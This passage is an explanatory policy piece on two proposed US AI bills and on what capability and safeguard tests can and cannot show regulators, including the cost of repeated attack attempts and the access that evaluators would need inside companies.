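Two proposed bills in the US Congress, neither enacted as of early December 2026, would turn parts of this argument into law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also shift some of the cost of a bad release to developers by making them liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

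Both would let the government block dangerous models, so regulators would mainly need evidence about danger. OpenAI's playbook distinguishes the claims that a test can support. To show what a model can do, testers should give it the best harness, tools and budget that a capable user would have. To compare two models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To show that safeguards are strong enough, testers should attack the safeguards as hard as a realistic opponent would.

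A single confirmed success can be enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability under the test's conditions. A low success rate offers little protection if an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 59 attempts. If each attempt costs $100, a success costs about $2,000 on average, which may be cheap for an attacker who can easily tell when an attempt has worked.

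The same 5% success rate would be nearly useless to an office worker. If a task takes an hour by hand, the model would save three minutes on average, and instructing it and checking its work would take longer than that. One success can therefore prove that a model is able to do a task without showing that it is useful.

Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is much harder than showing that it has one. OpenAI cites hacking tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute increased the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget, so the result was a lower bound. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released models in 2025 with extra safeguards when they could neither prove nor rule out that the models were dangerous.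 A regulator with approval powers would face the same uncertainty, and the law would have to specify who bears the burden of proof.

Even when a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability, how much harm people will do with it depends on how useful the model is to an attacker. Tests can overestimate that usefulness too, as the laboratory trial with novices suggested. A regulator might still reasonably restrict a model because of the ability alone, if one successful attack could be catastrophic.

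The two bills would give regulators different evidence. Under an approval rule, the regulator would have to decide before any public use, so it would depend on tests, internal use and perhaps a limited preview, if the law allows one before approval. Evaluators inside a company could follow what a model does for the staff over months. METR's experience suggests they would need time with the unreleased models themselves, records that the company can't withdraw during the evaluation, and the right to show their evidence to someone who can act on it.
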